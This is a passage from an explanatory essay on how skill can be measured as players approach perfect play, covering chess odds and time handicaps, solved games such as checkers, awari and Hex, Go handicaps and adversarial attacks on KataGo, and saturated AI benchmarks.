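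Fast games make that room look larger. In the same thread, *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objects that bullet and blitz prove nothing because blind errors are too easy to make, and asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that it is hard to persuade titled players to play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepts that the bots would perform several hundred rating points lower at long time controls. He also thinks that a strong grandmaster with three minutes and an extra second a move plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with 30 minutes and 10 seconds a move.

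His rook-odds results give a rough estimate of the effect. Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference of nearly 600 points. The opponents and conditions differed too, but most of the gap probably comes from how long people had to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes from the same effect that anyone who can beat the engine at knight odds in slow games has a "fair time control", a faster speed at which the match would be even.

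Whittington's objection is strongest for queen odds. Kaufman concedes that people usually have to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose with an extra queen. He says that some losses at smaller handicaps come from several small errors, and that a blunder at the end may come from pressure that has already used up most of the player's time. Whittington asked to see such games, but Kaufman had not yet had time to collect them.

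The Jerusalem games are better evidence that people don't lose only because they are rushed. Kaufman reports that the 18 losses at rook odds came mostly from complicated tactics that masters can usually see with enough time. The five people who beat Leela simplified into winning endgames. Nobody won with accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some people lost with 90–92%.

The 97% figure partly reflects how Lichess measures accuracy, so it doesn't show that the winners had to play like engines. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move lowers a player's estimated chance of winning. Someone who starts a rook ahead and stays clearly ahead loses little of that chance on any move, so almost any smooth win will get a high figure. The games do show that masters rarely managed such a win, even with 90 minutes and an extra rook.

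Kaufman and M. Ansari, who replied to his report on Nakamura, disagree about whether the bots have become better at chess or only better at fooling people. Ansari thinks they choose the trickiest move over the strongest and would probably do less well against other engines. Kaufman argues that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because having eight points of material against nine is better than four against five. In his tests, the odds bots do far better than ordinary engines at giving odds to programs trained on human games. He believes their advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear. The tests against human-like programs are partly circular because the bots trained against similar ones, but the results against people don't have this problem.

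Strong engines can also fail to win with an extra piece. In *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, Kaufman discusses tests in which Stockfish 11 gave knight odds to another engine, Arasan 22, and broke even. Arasan was rated 3141 on an engine list, and Kaufman considered it nearly 300 points stronger than Carlsen. The games started from randomised openings, and Kaufman expected Arasan to do better from normal ones. Even so, an engine stronger than any human failed to win many games from winning positions, although nobody had trained Stockfish to make those wins difficult.

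Joshi goes further and says that modern engines play "far from perfect chess" in complicated positions, so there is probably still plenty of room for improvement. The evidence is a set of positions, found by search-contempt, that the network misjudges before any search. In one, the network evaluates the position as level when it is close to lost for White. But an engine normally searches before it moves, and a longer search corrects this misjudgement. The example is therefore evidence more about the network's initial evaluation than about the moves a top engine would play.

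### Handicaps in time and computing power

An engine can also give odds by playing with less time. When the Stockfish team released version 11 in 2020, they estimated that the engine, running on an ordinary four-core computer, would be about level with the human world champion in a classical game if it had one-thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours for 40 moves, Stockfish would have 7.2 seconds, or less than a fifth of a second per move.

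That is an estimate, not a match result, and Stockfish has improved a great deal since. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, puts version 15 about 400 Elo above version 11 in very fast games. The team now says Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware.

A time handicap, unlike removing a piece, still starts the game from a position that neither side has lost. It also works between two engines far beyond human strength. When announcing version 17, the Stockfish team said that users upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

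*Useful data* shows how such a figure is measured. The developers played versions 17 and 14 against each other, first with equal time and then with extra time for version 14, to find how much extra time the older version needed to break even.

| Time for version 17 | Lead at equal time, ordinary openings | Lead at equal time, lopsided openings | Extra time version 14 needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
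| 10 seconds + 0.1 a move | 108 Elo | 165 Elo | about 6 times as much |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 a move | 72 Elo | 164 Elo | about 16 times as much |

Giving both engines more time cuts the lead from ordinary openings by a third, but widens the gap between them as measured by time odds. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the largest handicap in the listed matches was eight times as much time. In that match, from ordinary openings, version 17 had one-eighth of its opponent's time and was only 7 Elo ahead. Although 92% of the game pairs finished level, it won about three times as many pairs as it lost.

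The time handicap can also exaggerate a difference in skill, because an engine that gains little from extra time needs an enormous amount of it to make up even a small gap. The same developers found that, in games with five seconds a side, a 20% time advantage was worth about 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. Some of the rise from six times to 16 times must come from the smaller benefit of each extra second in longer games, so the rise doesn't mean that the difference in skill has more than doubled.

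In games that began from the lopsided openings, version 17's lead was almost the same at both speeds, 165 Elo and 164. So the extra thinking time did little to close the gap between the engines, and most of the fall from 108 to 72 came from the larger number of draws.

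## How close do strong players come where the right answer is known?

Matches between versions of Stockfish show how much better one version is than another, but not how often either makes a mistake. Counting mistakes requires positions whose result under perfect play is known. That result is known for all positions in awari, an African board game, for chess endings with few pieces, and for parts of checkers, a game in which one human came close to never losing.

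### How the checkers proof works

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) reported that perfect play leads to a draw, after computations that began in 1989. They worked backward from the end of the game (retrograde analysis) to build a database with the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and a second program searched forward from the start until its lines reached that database. Captures are mandatory, so pieces disappear quickly and the lines reach the database early.

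The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in five million. It could skip the rest because the proof often needs only a limit on a position's value. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. For one of them, the researchers showed that White's best reply leads to a draw, so Black can get at least a draw. For each of the other six, they only had to find one White reply that stops Black from winning, which showed that Black can't do better than a draw.

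The proof gives a strategy that never loses, but it doesn't establish whether those six moves draw or lose, so it isn't enough on its own to grade a player who opens with one of them.

### Had Marion Tinsley reached the ceiling?

The world champion Marion Tinsley lost only seven of the thousands of games he played in the last 45 years of his life, including title matches and casual games, according to Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996). Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) also counted seven losses, starting from 1948. Two of the seven were to Chinook in 1992, which leaves five earlier losses, although the 2007 paper mentions only three between 1950 and 1991.

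Tinsley could hardly have improved his results by losing less often. Suppose he played 2,000 games. Turning all seven losses into draws would have added 3.5 points to his total, raising his average score by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

Tinsley could have won more games. Most of his opponents played for a draw, and Schaeffer writes that in old age Tinsley won only as many games as he needed and drew the rest, sometimes from won positions. Draws were also easy to get when players could choose their own openings. The Independent described that form of the game as "effectively dead" at the top level, because anyone with a good enough memory could learn lines that force a draw. After every game in a title match was drawn, organisers began to choose the opening moves by lot. These openings ranged from certain draws to extremely difficult positions, so they served much the same purpose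 as lopsided openings in engine chess.

Tinsley beat Chinook in their 1992 checkers match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. A player can lose few games and still make errors, and Schaeffer's game-by-game account, *Man Versus Machine*, shows some from this match.

| Game | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tinsley won | Chinook played a losing move when another move would have drawn |
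| 7 | draw | Chinook had a lost position, but Tinsley missed the winning move |
| 8 | Chinook won | Tinsley tried to simplify a complicated position and chose the weaker of two moves |
| 14 | Chinook won | Tinsley made a mistake in an even position |
| 18 | Tinsley won | Chinook stopped responding in a drawn position, and its team resigned |

Game 7 counts as a draw, just like a game without errors. If its opening was sound, Chinook must have made a losing mistake, and Tinsley then missed the win. After the game Tinsley still thought the move he had rejected would only have drawn, and he didn't accept that it won until the next morning. Game 18, by contrast, had a winner although the final position was a draw. Game 12 is also among the 33 draws, but it was never played, because the two sides agreed to a draw to settle a problem caused by a software crash.

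An opponent has to see a mistake to punish it. In a 1990 exhibition game, Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move, and Tinsley immediately told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead and evaluated its position as better, but it would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that the move lost. A weaker opponent might well have let Chinook draw, and then nobody would have had much reason to look for the mistake.

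Tinsley and Chinook drew the first six games of their 1994 rematch before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Six draws are too few to show which of them was better by then.

Later analysis found mistakes in judgements that experts had long trusted. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that checkers masters considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. The Checker Maven published computer-assisted notes on Tinsley's win over Hellman. Ed Gilbert then checked the game more deeply, using a database of all positions with up to ten pieces. He found that the original position was a draw and that Hellman's real losing mistake came on move 18.

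People publish corrections like these because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts were wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, and they report only unimportant errors on the human side. Experts had also correctly believed for decades that checkers was a draw. The best players probably understood the common lines very well and made more of their mistakes in less familiar positions.

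### Thirty errors and three winners in awari

In awari, players move 48 stones around twelve pits, and whoever captures more than half the stones wins. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the value of all 889 billion positions that can arise and found that the game is a draw with perfect play. They then used these values to grade the eight games that Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion standard, played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad.

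A move counted as wrong if it led to fewer captures than another move would have. Marvin chose a right move only 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although people had expected nearly perfect play.

A wrong move can lose a stone without changing who wins. A player who could have won 26–22 and can now win only 25–23 is still winning. Romein and Bal's annotations give the value after every wrong move, so we can count both the errors that change the result and those that only lose stones.

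| Games | Wrong moves | Wrong moves that changed the result under perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| two draws without errors | 0 | 0 |
| three other draws | 16 | 13 |
| three games with a winner | 44 | 17 |

Half of the 60 wrong moves changed the game-theoretic value, yet only three games had a winner. The three imperfect draws contained seven, two and four such errors, which cancelled out in each game. In the last game, Marvin won despite making 13 wrong moves. Three of those moves gave up a winning position, but each time Softwari soon made another losing mistake.

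The programs had complete databases for positions with 34 stones or fewer, and each game stopped when it reached such a position. The percentages therefore describe only the earlier play, which the programs had to work out for themselves. The two programs looked well matched because neither could reliably exploit the other's mistakes, but Romein and Bal estimate that either would lose by about 27–21 to an opponent using the full database.

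The evidence from Othello is more favourable to strong programs. Takizawa's proof used 2,587 hypotheses about the values of positions, and *The Results of Our Othello Experiment* reports that all of them were correct. But these were judgements about selected positions, so they can't be compared with the share of right moves in a game.

### Leela and Stockfish in chess endings

Chess tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on nine types of ending with three or four pieces. The test included every distinct legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, so Leela didn't have to find the fastest win.

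They compared an early network, after little training, with one of the strongest available in 2021. Each network chose moves in two ways, first by playing its top suggestion without any search, and then after a search of 400 simulations, which is tiny by match standards. Adding up their results for the six four-piece endings gives these rates:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
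|---|---|---|
| early | 1 position in 10 | 1 in 120 |
| strong | 1 in 430 | 1 in 29,000 |

With the small search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings or in 2.4 million positions with a rook on each side. It did worst when each side had one pawn, making 423 mistakes in 4.7 million positions, or about one in 11,000.

More search usually helped, but some positions needed a lot of it. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela chose the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. In another, the network first chose a winning pawn move, but after 1,600 simulations the search switched to a king move that only drew. By 2,700 simulations it had returned to the pawn move.

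A newer test, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29 on endings with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. With a small search of up to 400 positions, tested on four endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

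These figures are weak evidence of how Stockfish performs at full strength. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, the maximum that Stockfish's rating setting allowed. Removing the search also takes away most of Stockfish's strength, because it relies on searching enormous numbers of positions with a small, fast network.

Each of these tests stops after one move, so it can't show whether an opponent would take advantage of a mistake. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Go that continued to the end of the game. It used late positions made up of separate regions, which a program can solve exactly by analysing each region and combining the results. White could win all 120 starting positions by half a point. An exact solver playing White won every game against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go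 program. When KataGo played White, searching 100 positions a move, it won 109 games and lost 11.

Against a perfect opponent, KataGo failed to win about 9% of the positions it could have won. The 120 positions came from only a few puzzles and the moves that followed from them, so they are not independent tests. The puzzles came from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames and are probably harder than most endings in real games.

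### Why an endgame error rate doesn't apply to a whole game

Multiplying Leela's error rate in endings by the length of a game gives an estimate that depends on which endings we choose. If Leela makes one mistake in 29,000 positions and a game lasts 60 moves, it should make a result-changing mistake in about one game in 480. If we use only the endings with one pawn each, the estimate is one game in 190, and if we use only those with one rook each, it is zero.

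The choice of ending matters even more without search. In two endings with five pieces each, counting kings, Stockfish made mistakes on drawn positions 7.5% of the time with a bishop and knight against a pawn, but less than 0.1% of the time with a queen and bishop against a pawn.

Most positions in a list of all legal positions have pieces scattered in ways that would hardly ever occur in a game, yet each counts as much as a common one. Haque and colleagues also left out positions where every move has the same value, which are common in real games, and this raises the measured error rate. But a middlegame with 25 pieces may contain far harder decisions than any ending with four, which would make the endgame rate too low. Engines in serious matches also search far more than 400 positions, and many can consult tablebases.

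The fast Stockfish games from lopsided openings show how far off the multiplication can be, since at least 43% of those game pairs contained an error that changed the result. These openings don't represent ordinary games either.

### Why nobody can grade a whole game of chess

To grade a chess game from the first move, we would need to know the value of each position in it and of the positions after every alternative move. Tablebases help only once seven or fewer pieces remain, and a game starts with 32. Researchers are still building the eight-piece tables.

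Even a proof that chess is a draw might not be enough to measure how close strong players come to perfect play, because a weak solution can leave out positions that arise after a mistake. Takizawa's proposed level between weak and strong can also leave out positions once both players have made mistakes, as they did in the imperfect awari draws. A strong solution would cover every reachable position, but it is out of reach even for much smaller games. Takizawa tried to list every reachable position in 6×6 Othello and ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

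Analysts therefore compare a player's moves with those of a stronger engine. Regan does this, though he trusts his version of the method only up to a rating of about 3100. The engine's evaluations are only a substitute for the true values, and the engine's mistakes distort the players' grades.

Human experts had the same problem when they annotated the awari games from 2000, before awari was solved. They wrote that Softwari stayed at least two stones behind after its sixth move in the last game, but according to Romein and Bal, it drew level three times. The experts also criticised one of Marvin's moves and recommended another that would have lost a stone.

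When an engine judges the moves, more computing power doesn't always correct its errors. In one of the Go endings, only one move wins. KataGo never chose it, even when searching up to 200,000 positions, and estimated the chance of winning at 30–34% when the win was in fact certain with correct play. If KataGo were the judge, it would count the winning move as a mistake.

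## Does skill keep showing in games that cannot be drawn?

KataGo's mistakes in those Go endings lost it whole games, because Go has no draws. If draws hide skill in chess, then stronger players should keep beating weaker ones in games without draws until somebody plays perfectly. We can check this exactly on small Hex boards, because a program already plays them perfectly. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in Go, but the programs are far above human level and people have studied their weaknesses closely.

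### Why Hex always has a winner

In Hex, Black tries to connect the top and bottom of a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and White tries to connect the left and right. A full board always has a winner. If water entered from the left and could flow only across White's stones, it would either reach the right side, which means White has connected, or be stopped by an unbroken chain of Black's stones from top to bottom. On a square grid, where four cells meet at a corner, both players could be blocked diagonally. This can't happen in Hex because only three hexagons meet at a corner.

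In Hex, the first player wins with perfect play, so two perfect players who take turns going first will win one game each. A 1–1 pair therefore corresponds to a draw in chess, and half a point a game is again the most anyone can average against a perfect opponent.

### Training up to a known ceiling

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method of self-play to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies of the networks at many points during training and had the copies for each board size play each other. Each pair played 1,024 games, with each side moving first in half of them.

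Jones stopped at 9×9 because that is the largest board on which an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly. Jones could therefore set the rating of perfect play at zero, so that a network's rating measures how far it is from perfect play.

The best networks improved in the same way on every board. With very little training computation, they played no better than random. With more, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computation until they levelled off at zero. The top networks scored about evenly with MoHex over 128 games, as a perfect player would. But even if a network scores exactly half in such a match, Jones's 90% interval extends about 50 Elo either way, so the networks may have made occasional losing mistakes.

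We can use the 500 Elo figure to work out how much a shortage of training lowers a player's score. A perfect player wins every game in which it moves first, so a weaker player can score against it only when moving first. The weaker player's win rate in those games is twice its overall score.

| Training computation, as a share of what perfect play needs | Rating | Score against a perfect player | Games won when moving first |
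|---|---|---|---|
| one-tenth | −500 | 5% | 11% |
| half | −150 | 30% | 59% |
| four-fifths | −50 | 43% | 86% |
| all | 0 | 50% | 100% |

In Hex, skill keeps showing almost until play is perfect. A network with half the training needed for perfect play would still lose about four in ten of the games it should win. The figures closest to perfect play are rough, because a smooth S-shaped curve fits the results about as well as Jones's straight lines.

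The lack of draws isn't quite the whole explanation, because equal rates of result-changing mistakes give equal rating gaps whether or not a game can be drawn. Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play, and a player makes a losing mistake in a fraction m of its games against a perfect opponent. It draws the rest and scores (1 − m)/2. Now suppose a Hex player moves first in half its games against a perfect opponent and gives up its winning position in a fraction m of them. It wins the rest of those games and loses all the games in which it moves second, so it also scores (1 − m)/2. Chess engines rarely make result-changing mistakes because the draw margin is wide.

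### When a curve flattens too early

Jones could tell that the curve had levelled off at perfect play only by comparing it with MoHex. Most individual training runs also levelled off, many of them below zero because the network was too small. Someone who had trained only small networks, without MoHex, might have mistaken their limit for perfect play.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that Elo ratings also rise with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate sections of the board. Both games can end in a draw, but the first player wins with perfect play, so they are closer to Hex than to chess.

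Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that ratings in checkers and Oware, a game in the same family as awari, rose with network size at first and then fell. Another set of Oware networks, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the reason for the fall. Neumann and Gros think the ratings fell because many lines of play in these games lead to the same few endings, which makes late positions unusually common in training. The largest networks got better at these late positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more. Ratings that stop rising with network size may therefore reflect a fault in the training.

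### How half a point rules out draws in Go

Go players place stones on a 19×19 grid and compete to control more of it. Black moves first, which is worth several points, so White receives compensation, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. Scores on the board are normally whole numbers, so the half point prevents a tied score.

Go has no draws because of how people choose to score it. With perfect play, Black would finish ahead by some fixed number of points before White's compensation is added. If White received exactly that number, every perfect game would be tied. The half point in the compensation turns all those ties into wins for the same colour, and in a close game it also turns a one-point error into a loss.

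A player who is well ahead can give up points without endangering the win. DeepMind's program AlphaGo won the first game of its 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, by only half a point. AlphaGo chose the moves most likely to win, regardless of the margin, so the narrow result doesn't mean the game was close.

### Two stones for the world number one

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and later beat Ke Jie 3–0, both without a handicap. In May 2018 a Chinese program, Golaxy, played 41 top professionals, taking White without any compensation, and lost only once. Programs also kept overtaking each other. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and that KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo. By 2022, KataGo's developers had used almost 30 times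 as much computation for training as they had needed for that win, and its networks had become stronger.

Professionals lose nearly all even games against such programs, so a handicap is again the better measure. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Retired professional Lee Sedol said in March 2026 that he had lost to AI even with two extra stones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

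The best recent test is a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world number one. Shin, then 18, had lost to a Korean program called HanDol in January 2019 and told Aju News that his generation of professionals would struggle to beat AI however hard they worked. Against KataGo he received a two-stone handicap, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. The article also reports that Shin had five hours a game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

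Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points, using a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*) and took the match 2–1.

If two stones are worth 17 points, KataGo gained about 12 points on Shin in the second game and about 5 in the third, and still lost both. The match suggests that the break-even handicap for the best human, with plenty of time, is near two stones. Three games can't settle it, because a player who wins only a quarter of such games would still win a three-game match about 16% of the time. KataGo might also be able to give more stones if it had longer to think. Professionals have learned from the programs since 2016, so a handicap against today's best player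 understates how much the programs have improved.

These games were slow, unlike most odds games in chess, so haste doesn't explain the ground Shin lost. But the two-stone handicap measures only the gap between KataGo and the best human, not how many stones a perfect player could give KataGo.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could see that network's output for any position, but they had no access to its weights.

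The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and KataGo had fewer points under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Human players would have counted some of the adversary's scattered stones as dead and given KataGo the win, so one could fairly call the adversary's wins a technicality. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary.

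The second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, gradually surrounds the group, and captures it. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to play well above human level, and training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it searched 10 million positions a move.

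The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur in ordinary play, and most amateurs can beat the adversary. No set of ratings can predict this circle. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97% score against KataGo would on its own put it about 600 points above KataGo.

Strong human players learned this opponent's method and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without computer help, so the weakness matters in practice even though the opponent trained against a private copy of its victim. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but these wins came earlier. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, which may well be right, though he started with two handicap stones.

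### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded quickly, and from December 2022 started a small share of the program's training games from hand-made positions that contained the cyclic attack. The original adversary then stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

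One of the other two defences alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the older design caused the weakness.

| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Games the attacker won |
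|---|---|---|---|
| hand-made positions (December 2023 network) | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| hand-made positions (May 2024 network) | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds of training | cyclic, trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| nine rounds of training | cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions a move to play above human level, so all of these defenders searched enough. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The other attacks are variations on the ring that differ in its size and in what is inside it. People find them all about equally easy to defend against.

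The defences did help. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, while in their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. They think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Nobody had managed this, though, and the adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computation used for its opponent.

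### Why match results can't certify near-perfect play

KataGo earned its reputation in games against people, other programs and versions of itself. Hardly any of these opponents tried to surround a ring of its stones, so it lost almost no games to this weakness and its rating kept rising. Although every game had a winner, the results didn't expose the problem, because a weakness affects the result only if it comes up in play and the opponent knows how to exploit it.

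The cyclic attack also beats several other leading Go programs that learned from self-play, so these programs could have played each other for years without finding it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that meets only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that all the copies misjudge. An idealised form of self-play does converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues also mention an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that in real games like Go, circles of players who each beat the next become rarer as skill increases. That may hold among programs that are all trying to play well, but it doesn't hold for an opponent trained to exploit one of them.

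Chess engines that draw every game with each other may likewise misplay positions that neither aims for. Regan assumes that Stockfish can score at least 25% against any opponent, but the same assumption would have been wrong for KataGo, which scored under 3% against the adversary.

This doesn't show that Stockfish has a weakness of the same size. Stockfish relies much more on search than KataGo does, and more search did make the cyclic attack less effective, though slowly. Opponents of many different designs have also tested Stockfish for years. Training an adversary against Stockfish, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, would test for such a weakness. If the adversary failed, a high minimum score would be more believable but not proven, because the original adversary also failed against the retrained KataGo before a modified version succeeded.

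### Go is also much larger than chess

We can't attribute the whole contrast between Go and chess to draws. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, against roughly 10^44 legal ones in chess, and its games often last well over 200 moves, counting both players. A longer and more varied game gives the better player more chances to gain small advantages. Go programs may also be further from perfect play than chess engines, in which case differences in their skill would show more clearly under any scoring rule.

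Hex cannot be drawn, and its range of skill widens on larger boards even though the rules stay the same. In Jones's fitted curves, the gap between random and perfect play grows from about 240 Elo on a 3×3 board to about 1,860 on a 9×9 board. The computation needed to reach perfect play grows about sevenfold each time the board gains a row and a column.

A cleaner comparison would keep the game the same and change only how often it is drawn. Starting chess games from lopsided openings comes close to this. In tests by Stockfish's developers, such openings more than doubled version 17's lead over version 14 at the slower of the two speeds tested.

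## When an AI test fills up, has ability stopped growing?

Developers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored from 0 to 100%. As two models both approach 100%, the gap between their scores must shrink. People then call the benchmark saturated, but the models' abilities may still differ widely.

The launch page OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for that model, released in September 2026, and for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

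| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive environments) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% |

Astra looks like a tiny improvement in the first and third rows, but the gaps in the other two rows are 92 and 42 points. Neither pair is a clean comparison, because exploring a new environment differs from solving a puzzle in more than difficulty, and OpenAI changed two settings in the software around Astra for ARC-AGI-3.

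Two models with similar scores on an easy test can have very different scores on a harder test of the same skill. Suppose each question on the easy test takes one step of reasoning, and one model gets 97% right and another 99%. Each task on the harder test takes 50 such steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the first model completes 0.97^50, or about 22%, of the tasks, and the second completes 0.99^50, or about 61%. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the true gap could be smaller.

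A gap of two points can also be luck, since it is only two questions on a test of 100. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has 41 private problems, and Astra's score of 97.6% there corresponds to solving 40 of them.

### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath also shows that a test's real ceiling can be below 100%. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set.

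If the answer key is wrong for a share e of the questions, a model that always gives the right answer scores only 1 − e. For the old FrontierMath, that score could have been as low as 58%, although the key may still have had the right answer for some of the flawed problems. Scores levelling off near such a ceiling would look the same on a graph as scores from models that had stopped improving.

Errors in an answer key can even reverse a ranking. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that scores 97% might be perfect, while one that scores 99% must have given the key's wrong answer on at least 2% of the questions. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions, or it may have learned the key's answers during training.

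### Joining many tests into one scale

Chess engine testers get around the draw margin by starting games from lopsided openings. AI test makers write harder tests, but no single test can track progress for long, because old models score near zero on the new tests and new models score near 100% on the old ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. They assumed that a model with ability C, taking a test with difficulty D, gets a score of

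score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with the test in place of the opponent. Ho and colleagues compare it to the ratings that chess websites give puzzles.

The researchers estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores by 179 models. A program adjusted the estimates until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests, much as common opponents link chess players in a rating pool. Only differences between C and D matter, so the researchers set the zero point by giving one old test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0.

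Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. With these numbers, we can use the formula to calculate what would happen if the test were harder but had the same slope.

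| Difficulty of the test | Expected score at 162 | Expected score at 166 |
|---|---|---|
| 145.4 (ARC-AGI) | 97% | 99% |
| 164 | 40% | 60% |
| 185 | 1% | 2% |

The first row is close to the scores OpenAI reported for ARC-AGI-1. A test with a difficulty halfway between the two models' abilities would separate their scores by about 20 points, and a much harder test would again show little difference. Chess openings have the same effect, since a pair of games from a hopelessly lopsided opening nearly always finishes 1–1.

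The slope also matters. Epoch AI gives the WeirdML test the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI. A test with a shallow slope takes longer to fill up but is worse at separating two models of nearly equal ability.

### What the joined scale leaves out

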